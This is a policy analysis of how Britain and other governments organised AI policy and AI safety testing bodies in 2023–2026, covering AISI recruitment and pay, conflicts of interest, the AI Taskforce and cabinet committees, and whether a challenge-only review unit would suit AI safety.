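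Like the Vaccine Taskforce, which was set up in the same year, NHS Test and Trace had an outsider in charge and a line to the prime minister. Its job was to find and isolate people with COVID-19, and it had a budget of up to £37 billion over two years. In March 2021 the Commons Public Accounts Committee found no clear evidence that it had made a measurable difference to the epidemic. Tracing infections is probably harder than buying vaccines, but a government that wants to copy the Vaccine Taskforce should still explain why it expects the Taskforce's results rather than Test and Trace's.

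### Drift in the Cabinet Office

Even a precise mandate can drift as people ask the unit to do things nobody planned. The Cabinet Office began as a secretariat and now advises on policy across most of government. Dominic Cummings, Boris Johnson's chief adviser in 2019 and 2020, says its founders agreed in 1916 that it must not advise the prime minister on policy, control appointments or interfere with ministers' responsibilities, and that it now does all three. He thinks it now controls the prime minister it was supposed to serve.

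Cummings relies on *A Man and an Institution*, John Naylor's history of the office under its first secretary, Maurice Hankey. The history of those years supports the general direction of Cummings's account, but Hankey gave policy advice from the start, whatever the founders had agreed. He already ran the secretariat of the government's main defence committee. In early 1917 he urged Lloyd George to protect merchant ships with convoys, and Lloyd George went on asking for his opinion.

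The growth wasn't steady either. After Lloyd George fell in 1922, his successor, Andrew Bonar Law, cut the secretariat heavily, and Hankey had to fight to stop the Treasury from absorbing it. Cummings's stronger claim, that the office controls prime ministers, is hard to reconcile with Thatcher abolishing one of its best-known units and Burnham rearranging the whole centre of government within days of taking office. Cummings has argued for closing the Cabinet Office, and that view shapes his account of its history.

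He is right that functions pile up in the Cabinet Office. The July 2026 changes moved equality policy, digital identity, the Public Sector Fraud Authority and the screening of investments for security risks out of it, to "slim down the centre of government". None of these has much to do with serving a cabinet. Governments tend to put such subjects there because they involve several departments, or because a prime minister wants to show that they matter. Both reasons apply to AI, which was moved into the Cabinet Office on the same day.

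A unit with only the power to challenge would probably end up drafting policy as well, because departments would ask it for help. Suppose an analyst tells the benefits department that its plan gives claimants no way to correct an error. The official in charge has a deadline and asks her to suggest a paragraph, and she writes a good one. The next year he calls her before he starts drafting. By the third year the unit is writing the section on appeals for every department, and nobody independent is reviewing it. A log of all the wording the unit supplies, open to ministers, would at least let them notice this happening.

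AISI has already moved some way from its original role. In its first progress report, the Frontier AI Taskforce (2023) argued that a "neutral third party" had to develop the tests for dangerous models, because companies would otherwise assess their own models. In November 2026 Burnham gave AISI the job of publishing details of new international standards. AISI may well be the best body to write them, but people find it difficult to be neutral about the quality of a standard they have written.

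### Size, cost and rank

The right size depends on how many proposals the unit must read and how closely. OIRA's 55 or so staff reviewed 500 to 700 rules a year after 1993, or roughly one a month each. At that rate a staff of twenty, the basic strength of the Central Policy Review Staff, could examine about 220 cabinet papers a year, provided it did not also have to write long reports such as the 442-page review of embassies. A much larger unit would start to need internal divisions, and its analysts would have to clear their objections with one another before raising them with a minister.

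Small central units cost little by the standards of government. In a written answer (Hansard, 1988), Thatcher put the Review Staff's cost in 1982–83, its last full year, at £1,109,000, an estimate based on the number of staff in post. On a comparable basis, the No. 10 Policy Unit cost £93,633 that year, about a twelfth as much, mainly because it then had only a handful of staff.

Abolishing the Review Staff probably saved less than the full £1,109,000 that Thatcher reported to parliament. The Policy Unit's cost rose by 65% in the following year, to £154,923, and reached an estimated £349,527 in 1988–89. Inflation accounts for some of that increase, and the unit still cost less than a third of what the Review Staff had. But Thatcher's figures leave out departments' own policy units and special advisers, which she had also named as replacements.

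These sums are tiny compared with the money at stake in the decisions. The reported subsidy of £12 million for a single Concorde was more than the Review Staff cost in total. A unit like that would pay for itself if it improved one large decision in a decade. This is a weak argument for any particular unit, because almost anyone who advises on large decisions can say the same, but it does suggest that governments shouldn't choose between designs for such a unit based on running costs.

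Rank matters mainly because it affects whether other officials respond. Civil Service World's *Director general appointed to lead AI Taskforce* (2026) reports that Ollie Ilott, who leads the 2026 AI Taskforce, is a director general. That is the grade just below permanent secretary. A challenge unit needs one or two people at about that level, who can tell a department's most senior official that a fraud estimate is wrong. It gains little from more of them, because the useful work is finding errors, which people of that rank rarely have time to do.

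### Officials, outsiders and how long they stay

Career officials know which table a department is likely to have left out and whom to ask for it. Outsiders are less likely to accept that something can't be done just because nobody has done it, and they don't depend on a permanent secretary for their next promotion. Heath's staff of 1971 was about half career officials and half outsiders, and the mixture seems to have worked.

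People worry about conflicts of interest in secondees from industry, but officials on loan from other government departments have them too, because they expect to go back. An official from the benefits department, for example, may have to challenge a plan written by the people he will be working for in eighteen months. The unit can keep him off his home department's papers, although those are the papers he understands best. It can also have its own head, rather than his old manager, write his appraisal.

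Secondments of two or three years are probably about right for technical staff, alongside some officials who stay longer and remember what the department said last time. Suppose that an outsider needs six months to learn how a cabinet paper comes about and which objections ministers take seriously. That is half of a one-year secondment but only a quarter of a two-year one. After five or six years she will know the system very well, but she may share its assumptions, and her technical knowledge will have aged, which happens quickly in AI.

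A challenge unit for AI also needs people who can tell whether a department's technical claims are true. A few are enough if the unit can ask AISI to run the tests, but someone has to know what to ask for. For example, if the benefits department reports that its AI agent passed 10,000 trials, a specialist will ask how many included a document written to deceive the agent, which a generalist might not think to do.

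### How AISI found its researchers

The British government had very few people with that knowledge in April 2023, when it announced £100 million for what became the Frontier AI Taskforce, as Computer Weekly reported. Ian Hogarth, a technology investor, chaired it. The Taskforce called itself "a start-up inside government" and aimed to give its researchers the same resources for safety work that they would have at Anthropic, DeepMind or OpenAI. This mattered because even well-paid researchers can't do much research without enough computing power.

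The Taskforce initially drew on people from other organisations, and the well-known names among them helped persuade others that its work was serious. In its first 11 weeks it recruited an advisory board that included Yoshua Bengio, one of the founders of modern AI, brought in professors from Oxford and Cambridge, and announced four research partnerships, according to the AI Security Institute's *First Progress Report*. The two founders of the Collective Intelligence Project, a non-profit, came on secondment to develop tests of AI's effects on society, the Frontier AI Taskforce reported.

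Even so, the second progress report described persuading leading researchers to join as the hardest challenge. Pay in the industry had "ballooned", and companies also offered prestige and the chance to learn from the best people in the field. Computer Weekly quoted the Taskforce as writing, "We can't compete on compensation, but we can compete on mission." AISI had more than 30 technical researchers by May 2024, according to the AI Security Institute's *Fourth progress report* (2024). AISI says it now has more than 100.

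Reports of AISI's total size differ. Rosa Del Mar's *Uk Aisi Institutional Capacity And Operating Model* (2026), an online digest of an interview with AISI's chief scientist, Geoffrey Irving, gives about 100 technical experts and 200 staff in all. The digest is a weak source, but its figures are consistent with AISI's own. The New York Times reported roughly 100 employees in 2026, probably counting only the technical staff.

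AISI pays its specialists far more than most civil servants get, by adding an allowance to an ordinary salary. An advertisement for one post, *Research manager alignment*, gives these rates:

| Level | Base salary | Technical allowance | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | £55,805 | £49,195–£59,195 | £105,000–£115,000 |
| 6 | £68,770 | £56,230–£66,230 | £125,000–£135,000 |
| 7 | £68,770 | £76,230 | £145,000 |

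At level 7 the allowance is more than half of total pay. It lets AISI pay experts well without making them manage large teams, as civil servants normally must to earn that much. AISI still can't match what AI companies pay. The New York Times reported that many AISI staff had turned down packages worth millions of dollars for what some called a government "tour of duty".

Salaries are a fairly small part of AISI's budget, which Mint's *AI oversight* puts at about £66 million a year. If all 100 technical staff earned the top rate, their pay would come to £14.5 million, or 22% of the budget. The rest has to cover other staff, computing and outside research. Mint reports that the government gave AISI £240 million in 2025, enough for between three and four years at the current rate. In October 2026 ministers promised another £120 million, according to The Straits Times' *Britain pledges more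 funding to guard against AI risks*. The Central Policy Review Staff cost perhaps £4 million or £5 million a year in today's money. Testing AI models is much more expensive than reading other people's papers, which is one reason for a challenge unit to use others' test results instead of producing its own.

Security vetting limits what some of the new recruits can do. The AI Security Institute can hire people of almost any nationality for technical jobs, but it warns applicants that security clearance usually requires at least two years of recent residence in Britain, and the highest level usually ten. Not every post needs clearance, but a researcher who has just arrived from San Francisco may best understand a flaw in a model and yet may be unable to attend the meeting about what an enemy could do with it. GovInsider's *Building resilience against evolving AI risks within the UK government*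 describes this problem, along with promotion structures so rigid that they frustrate specialists.

There seem to be no public figures on how many of AISI's researchers leave each year, but its leadership has changed quickly. Adam Beaumont, a former chief AI officer of the intelligence agency GCHQ, was interim director earlier in 2026. By November, Henry de Zoete and Nate Burnikell were the directors. Jade Leung, AISI's chief technology officer and the prime minister's AI adviser, gave up both full-time jobs at the end of September for personal reasons. She stayed on as AISI's vice-chair and took a part-time fellowship at Stanford's Hoover Institution, according to the Cabinet Office's *Dr Jade Leung appointed Vice-Chair of the AI Security Institute* (2026). Keeping some of her time is much better for AISI than losing all of it, but a vice-chair can't replace a full-time chief technology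 officer.

Changing the reporting line can also make staff leave. After Burnham abolished the science ministry, Hogarth warned that civil servants leave when they face random reorganisations, according to Raconteur's *Does Burnham's AI gamble risk UK tech ambition?*. Researchers who turned down much higher pay for the mission have little reason to put up with a year of arguments about which ministry they belong to.

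### People from AI companies

A body that hires the best AI specialists will hire many of them from the companies it examines. Leung once led OpenAI's governance team. According to the AI Security Institute (AISI), Irving and the research director, Chris Summerfield, have between them led teams at OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Oxford. Excluding such people would leave AISI with few staff who have seen how a frontier model is built, and the companies already give it no information about how they train their best models.

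Shares are the simplest conflict to deal with. Hogarth was an early investor in Anthropic and sold his stake after he joined the Taskforce. Anthropic was worth about $4 billion in early 2023, and in the spring of 2026 the New York Times reported that it could soon be worth $900 billion. Ignoring the effect of new share issues, he gave up the chance to multiply his money by more than 200. Hogarth called the decision "expensive" but right. Selling removed the conflict, because he no longer gains when Anthropic does well. This remedy works best for rich people with a public role. Some younger researchers hold company shares they can't easily sell, and may decide not to apply.

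A conflict of interest over a future job is harder to remove than one over an asset that can be sold. A researcher on a two-year contract who hopes to work at Google DeepMind afterwards has a reason to judge Gemini leniently, perhaps without noticing. AISI has at times recruited on such short terms. An earlier advertisement from the AI Safety Institute offered a loan or secondment of 12 to 24 months at £105,000 to £135,000.

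Britain's general remedy is its Business Appointment Rules, under which civil servants may need permission to take an outside job for up to two years after they leave. The government can impose a waiting period or forbid them to lobby their old colleagues. The rules make more sense for a senior official who retires to the board of a defence company than for a 28-year-old researcher whose profession has only a few large employers. Under a strict two-year ban, she would lose half of what most companies would consider her experience, so she would probably turn down AISI's offer.

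It might be better to pay departing staff to wait before joining an AI company. If 25 technical staff left each year, all on the top pay rate, and AISI paid each of them for a six-month wait, it would cost about £1.8 million, less than 3% of the budget. By the end of the wait, much of what they knew about unreleased models would be out of date. But staff would still want to be on good terms with their next employer, so AISI would also need to keep them away from models made by any company they had recently left or were talking to about a job.

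The published results don't suggest that AISI is lenient with any company. The New York Times reported that AISI had found major safety gaps in every leading model it had tested, including Anthropic's and Google's. That is reassuring, but nobody can know what a team with no friends at those companies would have found or chosen to emphasise.

AISI would have a reason to be tactful even if none of its staff had ever worked in the industry. It has no regulatory powers, so it needs companies' permission to test unreleased models. In April 2026 it was the only government body outside the United States that Anthropic allowed to test Mythos, which the company considered too dangerous to release to the public. A company that disliked AISI's report on one model could be slower to share the next. A legal right to test models before release would remove that worry and would probably do more for AISI's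 independence than any rule about where its researchers can work after they leave.

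## How governments coordinate AI policy in 2026

The mandates governments have written for AI bodies mostly require them to produce a strategy and get departments to follow it. None of the bodies described here that coordinate AI policy in Britain, Japan, South Korea, India, France and the United States is limited to challenging other people's proposals. Five questions help to tell them apart: whether the body may propose policy, whether it may challenge other people's proposals, whether it may block them, whom it reports to, and whether it also promotes the use of AI. The last question matters because a team that ministers judge by how many departments use AI has a reason to treat an awkward test result as a delay.

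Founding documents usually specify whether a unit can propose policy, but often not whether it can challenge departments. A team with the prime minister's backing can ask a department difficult questions without a written right to do so, but it may lose that influence when the prime minister loses interest. It therefore makes sense to classify these units by the powers that governments have announced or put into law, even though some will question departments more in practice than those powers suggest.

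### Britain's central function, 2023–24

Britain's first attempt at coordinating AI policy looked more like a challenge unit than its next attempt did. In March 2023 Rishi Sunak's government published a White Paper, *A pro-innovation approach to AI regulation*, which left AI to existing regulators, such as the Financial Conduct Authority for banks and Ofcom for broadcasting and online platforms. The government didn't want a new AI regulator or, at first, a new law. It asked the regulators to apply five principles covering safety, transparency, fairness, accountability, and people's ability to contest a decision that harms them.

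Under this plan, a program that screens job applicants could concern both the data protection regulator and the equality regulator, and each might leave it to the other. The White Paper therefore promised a set of central functions, soon known as "the central function", and the government gave the work to a team in the science ministry. The team was supposed to monitor the risks of AI across the whole economy, including those that no regulator covered. It would also check whether regulators were applying the principles consistently and whether the arrangement was working.

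In February 2024 ministers wrote to the main regulators and asked them to publish their approach to AI by 30 April. Each regulator was to describe the risks in its sector, the skills it had for dealing with them, and its plans for the next year. The Financial Conduct Authority, Ofcom and the Information Commissioner's Office were among those that did. Nobody could have forced them, because the government had put off a plan to give regulators a legal duty to take account of the principles. The government offered £10 million to improve AI skills across all the regulators, an amount the House of Commons science committee considered clearly insufficient.

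These requests were much like OIRA's prompt letters, since the government named a subject, set a deadline and left the answer to the regulator. They were reasonably successful at getting answers, but the central function had no standard as precise as the Delivery Unit's four-hour limit for judging those answers. A regulator can truthfully reply that its rules already require fairness, and a small central team will find that hard to dispute.

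The central function also had no role in what departments proposed. If the benefits department had planned its AI agent in 2024, the central function could have asked the Information Commissioner's Office how it regulates such systems, but nobody had to show the central function the department's draft. It could therefore challenge regulators to some extent, but it couldn't challenge a department's proposal before a cabinet decision, as a challenge unit does.

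The government had also promised a steering committee of officials and regulators, and a 2024 consultation on a register of AI risks. Sunak lost the election that July, and no government seems to have published the register. Labour doesn't appear to have announced that it was ending the central function, but ministers became more interested in growth. The AI Opportunities Action Plan, which the government published in January 2025, recommended that regulators report every year on how they had enabled AI-driven innovation and growth. Regulators had been asked about risks a year earlier, and they will prepare differently if they expect to report on growth.

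The team probably found it harder to question bodies that answered to other ministers or to none because it sat inside a weak new ministry, the science ministry DSIT. Dunlop's comment for the Institute for Government, *Demolishing DSIT risks losing focus, expertise and coordination*, defends the ministry but concedes that it struggled at first to influence the rest of government.

### The end of the science ministry

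In July 2026 Andy Burnham abolished that ministry, three years after Sunak created it. According to Dunlop, Burnham split its work three ways. Science and innovation went to an enlarged business department. Digital policy went to the culture department, along with the Government Digital Service, which builds online services and includes the government's AI incubator. Responsibility for AI went to the Cabinet Office and a new Office for the Prime Minister and the Cabinet.

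The new office combines No. 10, Burnham's second base in Manchester (No. 10 North), and the core Cabinet Office staff who serve the prime minister and cabinet, according to The Stack's *Patrick Vallance put in charge of new UK AI taskforce*. Former Cabinet Secretaries had disagreed about whether No. 10 and the Cabinet Office were one organisation, and Burnham has largely settled that argument by putting them under one name. But this makes it harder to explain what it means for a central staff to report to ministers collectively, a question that embarrassed Lord Jellicoe in 1970 when he couldn't answer it. If somebody from the new office questions the benefits minister's plan, she can't easily tell whether the question comes from the cabinet's staff or the prime minister's.

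### The AI Taskforce

Burnham's government announced the AI Taskforce on 24 July. According to its press release, *AI to power change at the heart of government*, the Taskforce's "fundamental purpose" is to direct and implement the government's AI strategy. It also leads AI adoption across the public sector. It can therefore propose policy, press departments to carry it out, and promote the technology, which makes it very different from a unit that can only challenge.

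The Taskforce reports to the Cabinet Secretary, Antonia Romeo, and to Kanishka Narayan, the AI minister, but its chair, Patrick Vallance, reports directly to the prime minister. This could be useful, because Vallance can go to Burnham when a department is holding something up. But the prime minister could also hear one opinion while the officials hear another. Romeo heads the civil service, whose staff would have to run the benefits agent and deal with its mistakes. If she thought the agent needed another six months of testing and Vallance thought it was ready, it isn't clear whose view would count as the Taskforce's.

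It isn't entirely clear who leads the Taskforce either. The government's press release names Narayan as its leader, but Civil Service World reported in August that Ollie Ilott would lead it. Presumably Narayan sets the political direction and Ilott runs the staff. Vallance is the chair, so a department might still reasonably contact any of the three.

The government also exaggerates when it claims that AI is at the very centre of government for the first time. In 2023 Ian Hogarth, who chaired the taskforce that became AISI, already reported directly to the prime minister and the technology secretary (*Tech entrepreneur Ian Hogarth to lead UK's AI Foundation Model Taskforce*). Jade Leung, who became the prime minister's AI adviser in 2025, reported to the same two people (*Appointment of Jade Leung as the Prime Minister’s AI adviser*). Burnham's real changes were to put the whole AI strategy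 in the prime minister's office and to give the AI minister a seat at cabinet meetings.

Ilott's career makes him a sensible choice. He was a founding director of AISI, worked in the prime minister's private office, and led the strategy team of the Cabinet Office's COVID Taskforce, according to his official biography, *Interim Director General, Artificial Intelligence*. Someone who helped build AISI, which tests models, is less likely than most officials to accept a company's word that a model is safe.

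AISI's move to the centre put it beside the officials who promote AI, but one official was already responsible for both promoting and testing AI before Burnham's reorganisation. From August 2025 Ilott was the science ministry's interim director general for AI, a post further from the prime minister, and his responsibilities included both "AI opportunities" and AISI.

Leung's new posts also combine the two jobs. In September she gave up her full-time roles and became both security adviser to the Taskforce and vice-chair of AISI. The Cabinet Office said she would continue to give strategic advice on safety and security, and that the government would appoint a new prime ministerial adviser on AI "in due course". Her position should help AISI's findings reach the people writing the strategy. It would be awkward if AISI found a serious flaw in something the Taskforce had already endorsed, because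 she would have advised the Taskforce and would be helping to govern AISI.

The government hasn't announced any right for the Taskforce to see departments' drafts, attach comments to cabinet papers or stop a proposal. Tech.eu noted at the launch that there were few details about its remit. The Taskforce can probably see most of what it wants as long as Burnham supports it. Its incentive is a larger problem. If the benefits department proposed its agent now, the Taskforce would be the natural team to help the project along and would have little reason to ask how the agent might go wrong.

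### The case for the move, and the Institute for Government's objections

The government justifies moving AI to the centre mainly on grounds of speed and authority. It says that an empowered unit with clear accountability to the prime minister can get extraordinary results, and Narayan has argued that the technology is important enough to justify a place at the cabinet table. *Burnham Has a Narrow Window to Shape UK AI Policy* (Cavanaugh and Singer, 2026) quotes his warning that countries have only a "narrow window to decide whether they shape AI or get shaped by it".

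Dunlop calls the reorganisation a mistake. The science ministry could consider AI together with other new technologies, the infrastructure they need and the government's own digital services. Narayan has responsibilities in two departments, neither of which contains the Government Digital Service. Dunlop expects coordination between the three departments that inherited the ministry's work to be harder, because each has a wider brief than the ministry had. She argues that if Burnham was worried about the ministry's effectiveness, he should have given it more backing.

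She also points out that reorganisations are expensive. New computer systems, matching salaries and lost staff time can together cost a government hundreds of millions of pounds. The AI Taskforce costs far less, so most of this money would not pay for coordination.

Dunlop is most convincing about adoption. The Government Digital Service struggled to transform other departments when it was in the Cabinet Office, so being close to the prime minister isn't enough. The Taskforce is now responsible for getting the public sector to use AI, but many of the people who know how to build the services work for the culture secretary, so it will need to work with that department before it can coordinate the others.

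Her argument is weaker on safety. AISI needs ministers to read its findings more than it needs to share an office with web designers, and the science ministry's early lack of clout is a reason to doubt that it could have made ministers read them. The Institute for Government's own *Power with purpose* had recommended combining No. 10 with the core of the Cabinet Office in a new department, so the institute isn't opposed to a stronger centre. One can think Burnham was right to strengthen the centre but wrong to break up a ministry at the same time.

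Dunlop ends by accepting that the change has happened and asking for clearer responsibilities. This request seems to be the most useful part of her criticism. A department can work under almost any arrangement if it knows whom to send a draft to, but it may not know when the Taskforce, the Cabinet Office and the culture department are all involved.

### The AI Cabinet Committee

On 30 November 2026, after the cyberattack and AISI's letter, Burnham added a committee of ministers, the AI Cabinet Committee, which he chairs. 10 Downing Street said the committee's purpose was to unlock the opportunities of AI while managing it safely, and LBC reported that it would oversee the government's work on AI. The announcement named no other members and included no terms of reference.

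A British cabinet committee can normally take decisions that bind the whole government, so the committee is the only one of Burnham's new bodies that could formally stop a department's plan. It could also settle disputes between departments and set limits for all of them, which are the sixth and seventh steps on Metcalfe's scale. The Taskforce has no announced authority to do either.

The committee's membership will strongly affect what it discusses. A committee of the security, science and foreign ministers might discuss the danger of AI systems that build their own successors but never consider how AI is used to handle benefits claims. If the ministers who run large services dominate it, they may spend most of their time on savings. Burnham has reasonably given it both subjects, but the more urgent one will usually take up the meeting.

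The committee will also need someone to tell it what is wrong with the papers it receives, or the usual result will be negative coordination. If the Taskforce both writes the strategy and briefs Burnham, the chair, on it, he will hear the same opinion twice. AISI could supply an independent view on technical questions, but the government hasn't announced that AISI will have the right to comment on the committee's papers.

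### An outside panel for government projects

One small British body has the word "challenge" in its mandate. The Government Digital Service set up a Responsible AI Advisory Panel of people from the public sector, industry, universities and civil society to provide "constructive challenge and advice" and help shape standards. *Update from the GDS Responsible AI Advisory Panel*, by the panel's chair (Tennison, 2026), reports that the panel is operating as a pilot and met first in March 2026 and again in June.

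The panel had begun to offer early advice and challenge to government teams building AI services, including one working on AI tutors for school pupils. It soon found that language models' answers are hard to test, especially when a public body has no set of questions that have already been answered well and correctly. The benefits agent would have the same problem, because a department can hardly measure how often its agent gets claims wrong without a record of correct answers.

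This work is useful, and it happens while a team can still change its design. But the panel looks at projects, not at proposals on their way to cabinet, and its advice can go to the same organisation that wants the projects to succeed. Some of its work also goes beyond challenge. Tennison says it could advise ministers on strategy and offer advice on how to spread responsible practices. A month after she wrote this, Burnham broke up the ministry whose ministers the panel expected to advise.

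### Japan, South Korea, India and France

Japan has put its whole cabinet in charge of AI policy. In May 2025, parliament passed a law to promote AI, which created an AI Strategic Headquarters that September. The prime minister heads it, and all the other ministers are members. It drafts the government's basic plan for AI, and cabinet approved the first one in December 2025. One of the plan's aims is to make Japan the easiest country in the world in which to develop and use AI. The law also lets the headquarters ask ministries for documents and explanations, a power that would be useful to a challenge unit. But the headquarters also writes the plan, and every minister who might object to it is a member. The arrangement should be good at producing a common policy, but nobody has the separate job of looking for faults in that policy.

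South Korea's president, Lee Jae-myung, chairs the National AI Strategy Committee, which replaced an earlier committee in September 2025 and combines ministers with outside experts. Under the country's AI Basic Act, in force since January 2026, the science minister prepares a national plan every three years and the committee must approve it, so it can block the plan. It can also recommend that public bodies make changes, and if it asks for a change in the law or the rules, the head of the body must draw up a plan for making it. OIRA's prompt letters never had that much force. This does much to solve the problem of proposals that nobody makes, but it does so by letting the centre choose the policy. The committee also promotes AI, since it is supposed to make South Korea one of the world's three leading AI powers.

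India's AI Governance Group comes from guidelines that the IT ministry published in November 2025. Under them, the group would bring together ministries, advisory bodies and regulators such as the central bank. Technical experts would advise it, and the country's AI safety institute would help with testing and research. It would coordinate policy, look for gaps in existing laws and recommend changes. India, like Sunak's Britain, preferred to rely on existing laws and regulators, so the group would do much of what the British central function was meant to do. One advantage is that regulators would take part in the group's discussions instead of responding to written requests, though they might still use their membership mainly to protect their own powers. The guidelines also make wider use of AI a goal, and don't give the group a general veto over what ministries propose.

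France launched INESIA, its national institute for the evaluation and security of AI, in January 2025 without creating a new legal organisation. INESIA links four existing ones: the national cybersecurity agency, the computing research institute Inria, the national testing laboratory, and a team that advises the state on digital platforms. The secretariat for defence and national security, which works for the prime minister, steers it jointly with the economy ministry's directorate for businesses. INESIA evaluates AI systems, studies their risks and supports regulation, but it doesn't write the national AI strategy. It can produce its own evidence, as a challenge unit needs to, but it lacks the powers such a unit also needs, because no minister has to show it a proposal or answer its findings in cabinet. The directorate for businesses also has the job of helping French companies grow.

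### The American Super Intelligence Force

On 4 October 2026 President Trump named Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, to lead a "Super Intelligence Force". The name follows an executive order that replaces the term "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence", as the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) describes. The group is to coordinate the federal government's work on AI and report to Trump and his chief of staff, Susie Wiles, according to Fortune's *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026).

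The group is temporary. *White House's AI task force gets to work* (Gold, 2026) reported that it adopted its charter at its first official meeting on 15 October, which started a 120-day period. That gives the group until about 12 February 2027. The group also commissioned a report from the president's council of science advisers on three areas of risk: cybersecurity and critical infrastructure, biological and other dual-use risks, and the control and accountability of models.

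The charter lets the group propose policy. The group must send Trump a report on AI risks, civil liberties, standards for advanced models and the possible effects of excessive regulation, according to Hindustan Times' *Trump launches 'Super Intelligence Force'*. It is also supposed to examine whether the law should require AI companies to tell the government about security breaches and attempts to bypass safeguards. That requirement would be a substantial new rule. A unit that could only challenge policy could have asked why no such rule existed, but could not have drafted one.

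The group's main difficulty is that its members disagree. *Inside Trump's new AI playbook* (Curi, 2026) describes the group's task as reconciling "fiercely divided Cabinet factions". Wiles and the Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, have quietly encouraged some oversight of AI companies. Emil Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief and one of the group's three vice-chairs, is wary of anything that might slow the companies down. David Sacks, Trump's former AI adviser, whom the reported charter lists as an outside participant, is wary too.

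This is close to the situation for which George recommended multiple advocacy. The rivals are in the same group, and Clayton is expected to bring them together, much as he does with the intelligence agencies. George would probably have worried about Clayton's other job, because those agencies have their own interest in what happens to the most powerful models. Part of the group's answer was also decided in advance. Scott Kupor, another vice-chair, told Curi that the group works under Trump's explicit instruction that innovation can't be bottlenecked. Members can argue honestly within that limit, but anyone who thinks one kind of model needs a bottleneck will have trouble getting a hearing.

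The group has modest powers over other parts of the government, and nothing in its reported charter lets it return or stop an agency's draft rule. OIRA can already return significant rules about AI, including those from the Federal Trade Commission, whose chairman, Andrew Ferguson, is the group's third vice-chair. But OIRA has little chance to use that power while the president prefers voluntary agreements to rules.

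The group has become involved in one of those agreements, an accord on AI safety that six companies signed at the White House in September. In early October, El Cronista's *What is Trump’s ‘Super Intelligence Force’?* noted that nothing released so far gave the group a role in enforcing it. But CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* reports that members of the group met the companies on 3 December to agree on dates for carrying it out. The companies agreed to form internal teams and hire outside auditors by the end of the year, and to have minimum standards for their internal controls by 31 January 2027, so they may hire the auditors a month before the standards are ready.

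Tony Blair's Delivery Unit worked in roughly the same way, agreeing on dates and later checking whether they were met. This may well work for companies that want to stay on good terms with the president. But the Delivery Unit pressed departments whose budgets the Treasury controlled, whereas these companies signed voluntarily. Democrats have similarly criticized the group itself. Representative Lori Trahan argued that it lacked a durable strategy with authority from Congress, Hindustan Times reports.

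American officials have reportedly also drawn their model testers towards the centre, though less openly than Britain did. The Commerce Department has an independent division that works on AI safety, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence. According to PBS News' *AP sources* (2026), officials there were recently asked to report informally to a White House office, which raised concerns about their independence. If the story, which relies on unnamed sources, is right, the informality is the worrying part, because nobody can easily ask who saw a finding and what they did with it when the reporting line doesn't officially exist. AISI's move to the prime minister's office has its own risks, but it is public, so a member of parliament can ask those questions.

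### Where challenge is missing

Several governments have bodies that each have some of the features of a challenge-only unit. AISI and INESIA can test a technical claim, but neither has a right to see departments' proposals. The British panel can question a project but doesn't report to cabinet, and OIRA can return a draft rule but doesn't specialise in AI. The Japanese headquarters can demand documents, but it also wrote the plan.

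No government in this group seems to have tried a challenge-only unit for AI and abandoned it, so the absence of such units is only weak evidence that they wouldn't work. A simpler explanation is that a president or prime minister who creates an AI body usually wants to announce a strategy, and a team that questions other people's strategies is less appealing to announce. Governments also worry about falling behind in AI, which gives them a reason to ask the same body to coordinate policy and speed up adoption.

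In the table, "none announced" means that the government has not publicly given the body that power, though the body may still have similar influence in practice. The entry for India describes the group as the 2025 guidelines proposed it.

| Body | Proposes policy | Challenges proposals | Blocks proposals | Reports to | Promotes AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| UK central function, 2023–24 | Could advise on changes to the regulatory framework | Could question regulators, but not departments' drafts | No | Science ministry | Partly |
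| UK AI Taskforce | Yes | None announced | None announced | Cabinet Secretary and AI minister; its chair to the prime minister | Yes |
| UK AI Security Institute | Yes, on international standards | Tests models, but has no announced right to see departments' proposals | No | Office for the Prime Minister and the Cabinet | No |
| UK AI Cabinet Committee | Through its members | Yes, in discussion | Probably, as a cabinet committee | Cabinet; the prime minister chairs it | Yes |
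| UK Responsible AI Advisory Panel | Helps shape standards and may advise ministers | Yes, for individual projects | No | Government Digital Service | Only responsible use |
| Japan's AI Strategic Headquarters | Yes | Can ask ministries for documents and explanations | In effect, because all ministers belong to it | Cabinet; the prime minister heads it | Yes |
| South Korea's National AI Strategy Committee | Yes | Yes | Yes, for the national plan | The president, who chairs it | Yes |
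| India's AI Governance Group | Yes | Looks for gaps in laws and regulation | No general veto | Central government | Yes |
| France's INESIA | No | Supplies evidence only | No | The prime minister's defence and security secretariat, and the economy ministry | Not directly |
| US Super Intelligence Force | Yes | None announced | None announced | The president and his chief of staff | Yes, through American leadership in AI |

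## Whether a challenge-only unit suits AI safety

Because there is no working example of a challenge-only unit for AI, the case for one rests on how departments and ministers usually behave. It assumes that departments write most of the proposals that involve AI, that they underrate risks to other people, that a neutral critic with technical knowledge would catch those risks, and that ministers would listen to the critic. The unit needs all four assumptions to hold, and at least one fails in several of the situations that matter most for safety.

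### Testing the premises

Departments write most proposals to use AI in public services, but companies, most of them American, decide when to release the most capable models. Since July 2026 the government's AI strategy has come from the centre, while policy on AI safety comes from several places. In a speech on 12 October, reported by Infosecurity Magazine, the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, announced that he and two other ministers would lead the use of AI to find weaknesses in government computers. Dan Jarvis, the security minister, would run a programme against cyberattacks, and the culture department would work with AISI and the National Cyber Security Centre on incidents involving AI agents. A challenge unit would have had plenty to review, though some of it would have come from a minister at the centre rather than a department.

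There is reasonable evidence that departments underrate risks, both to themselves and to others. In the Joint Committee on the National Security Strategy's *UK Resilience* (2023), a record of evidence to parliament, Lord Harris of the National Preparedness Commission warned that lead departments may think only about their own area and may be too close to the main companies in it. Another witness, the cyber specialist Rois Ni Thuama, said that the government had set compulsory minimum standards for cyber security in 2018, but that five years later only 38% of 371 government web domains met the one she had looked at. Those departments were neglecting a danger to themselves, which suggests that they were busy or disorganised more than selfish, so a critic who points out the harm to others won't fix the problem.

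The centre of government can also be wrong. Ord, Mercer and Dannreuther (2021) note in *Future Proof*, a report for the British think tank the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, that the Cabinet Office, in its last National Risk Register before COVID-19, expected a new infectious disease other than flu to kill up to 100 people. A challenge unit that relied on that register would have had little reason to ask the health department why its pandemic plan didn't include a lockdown.

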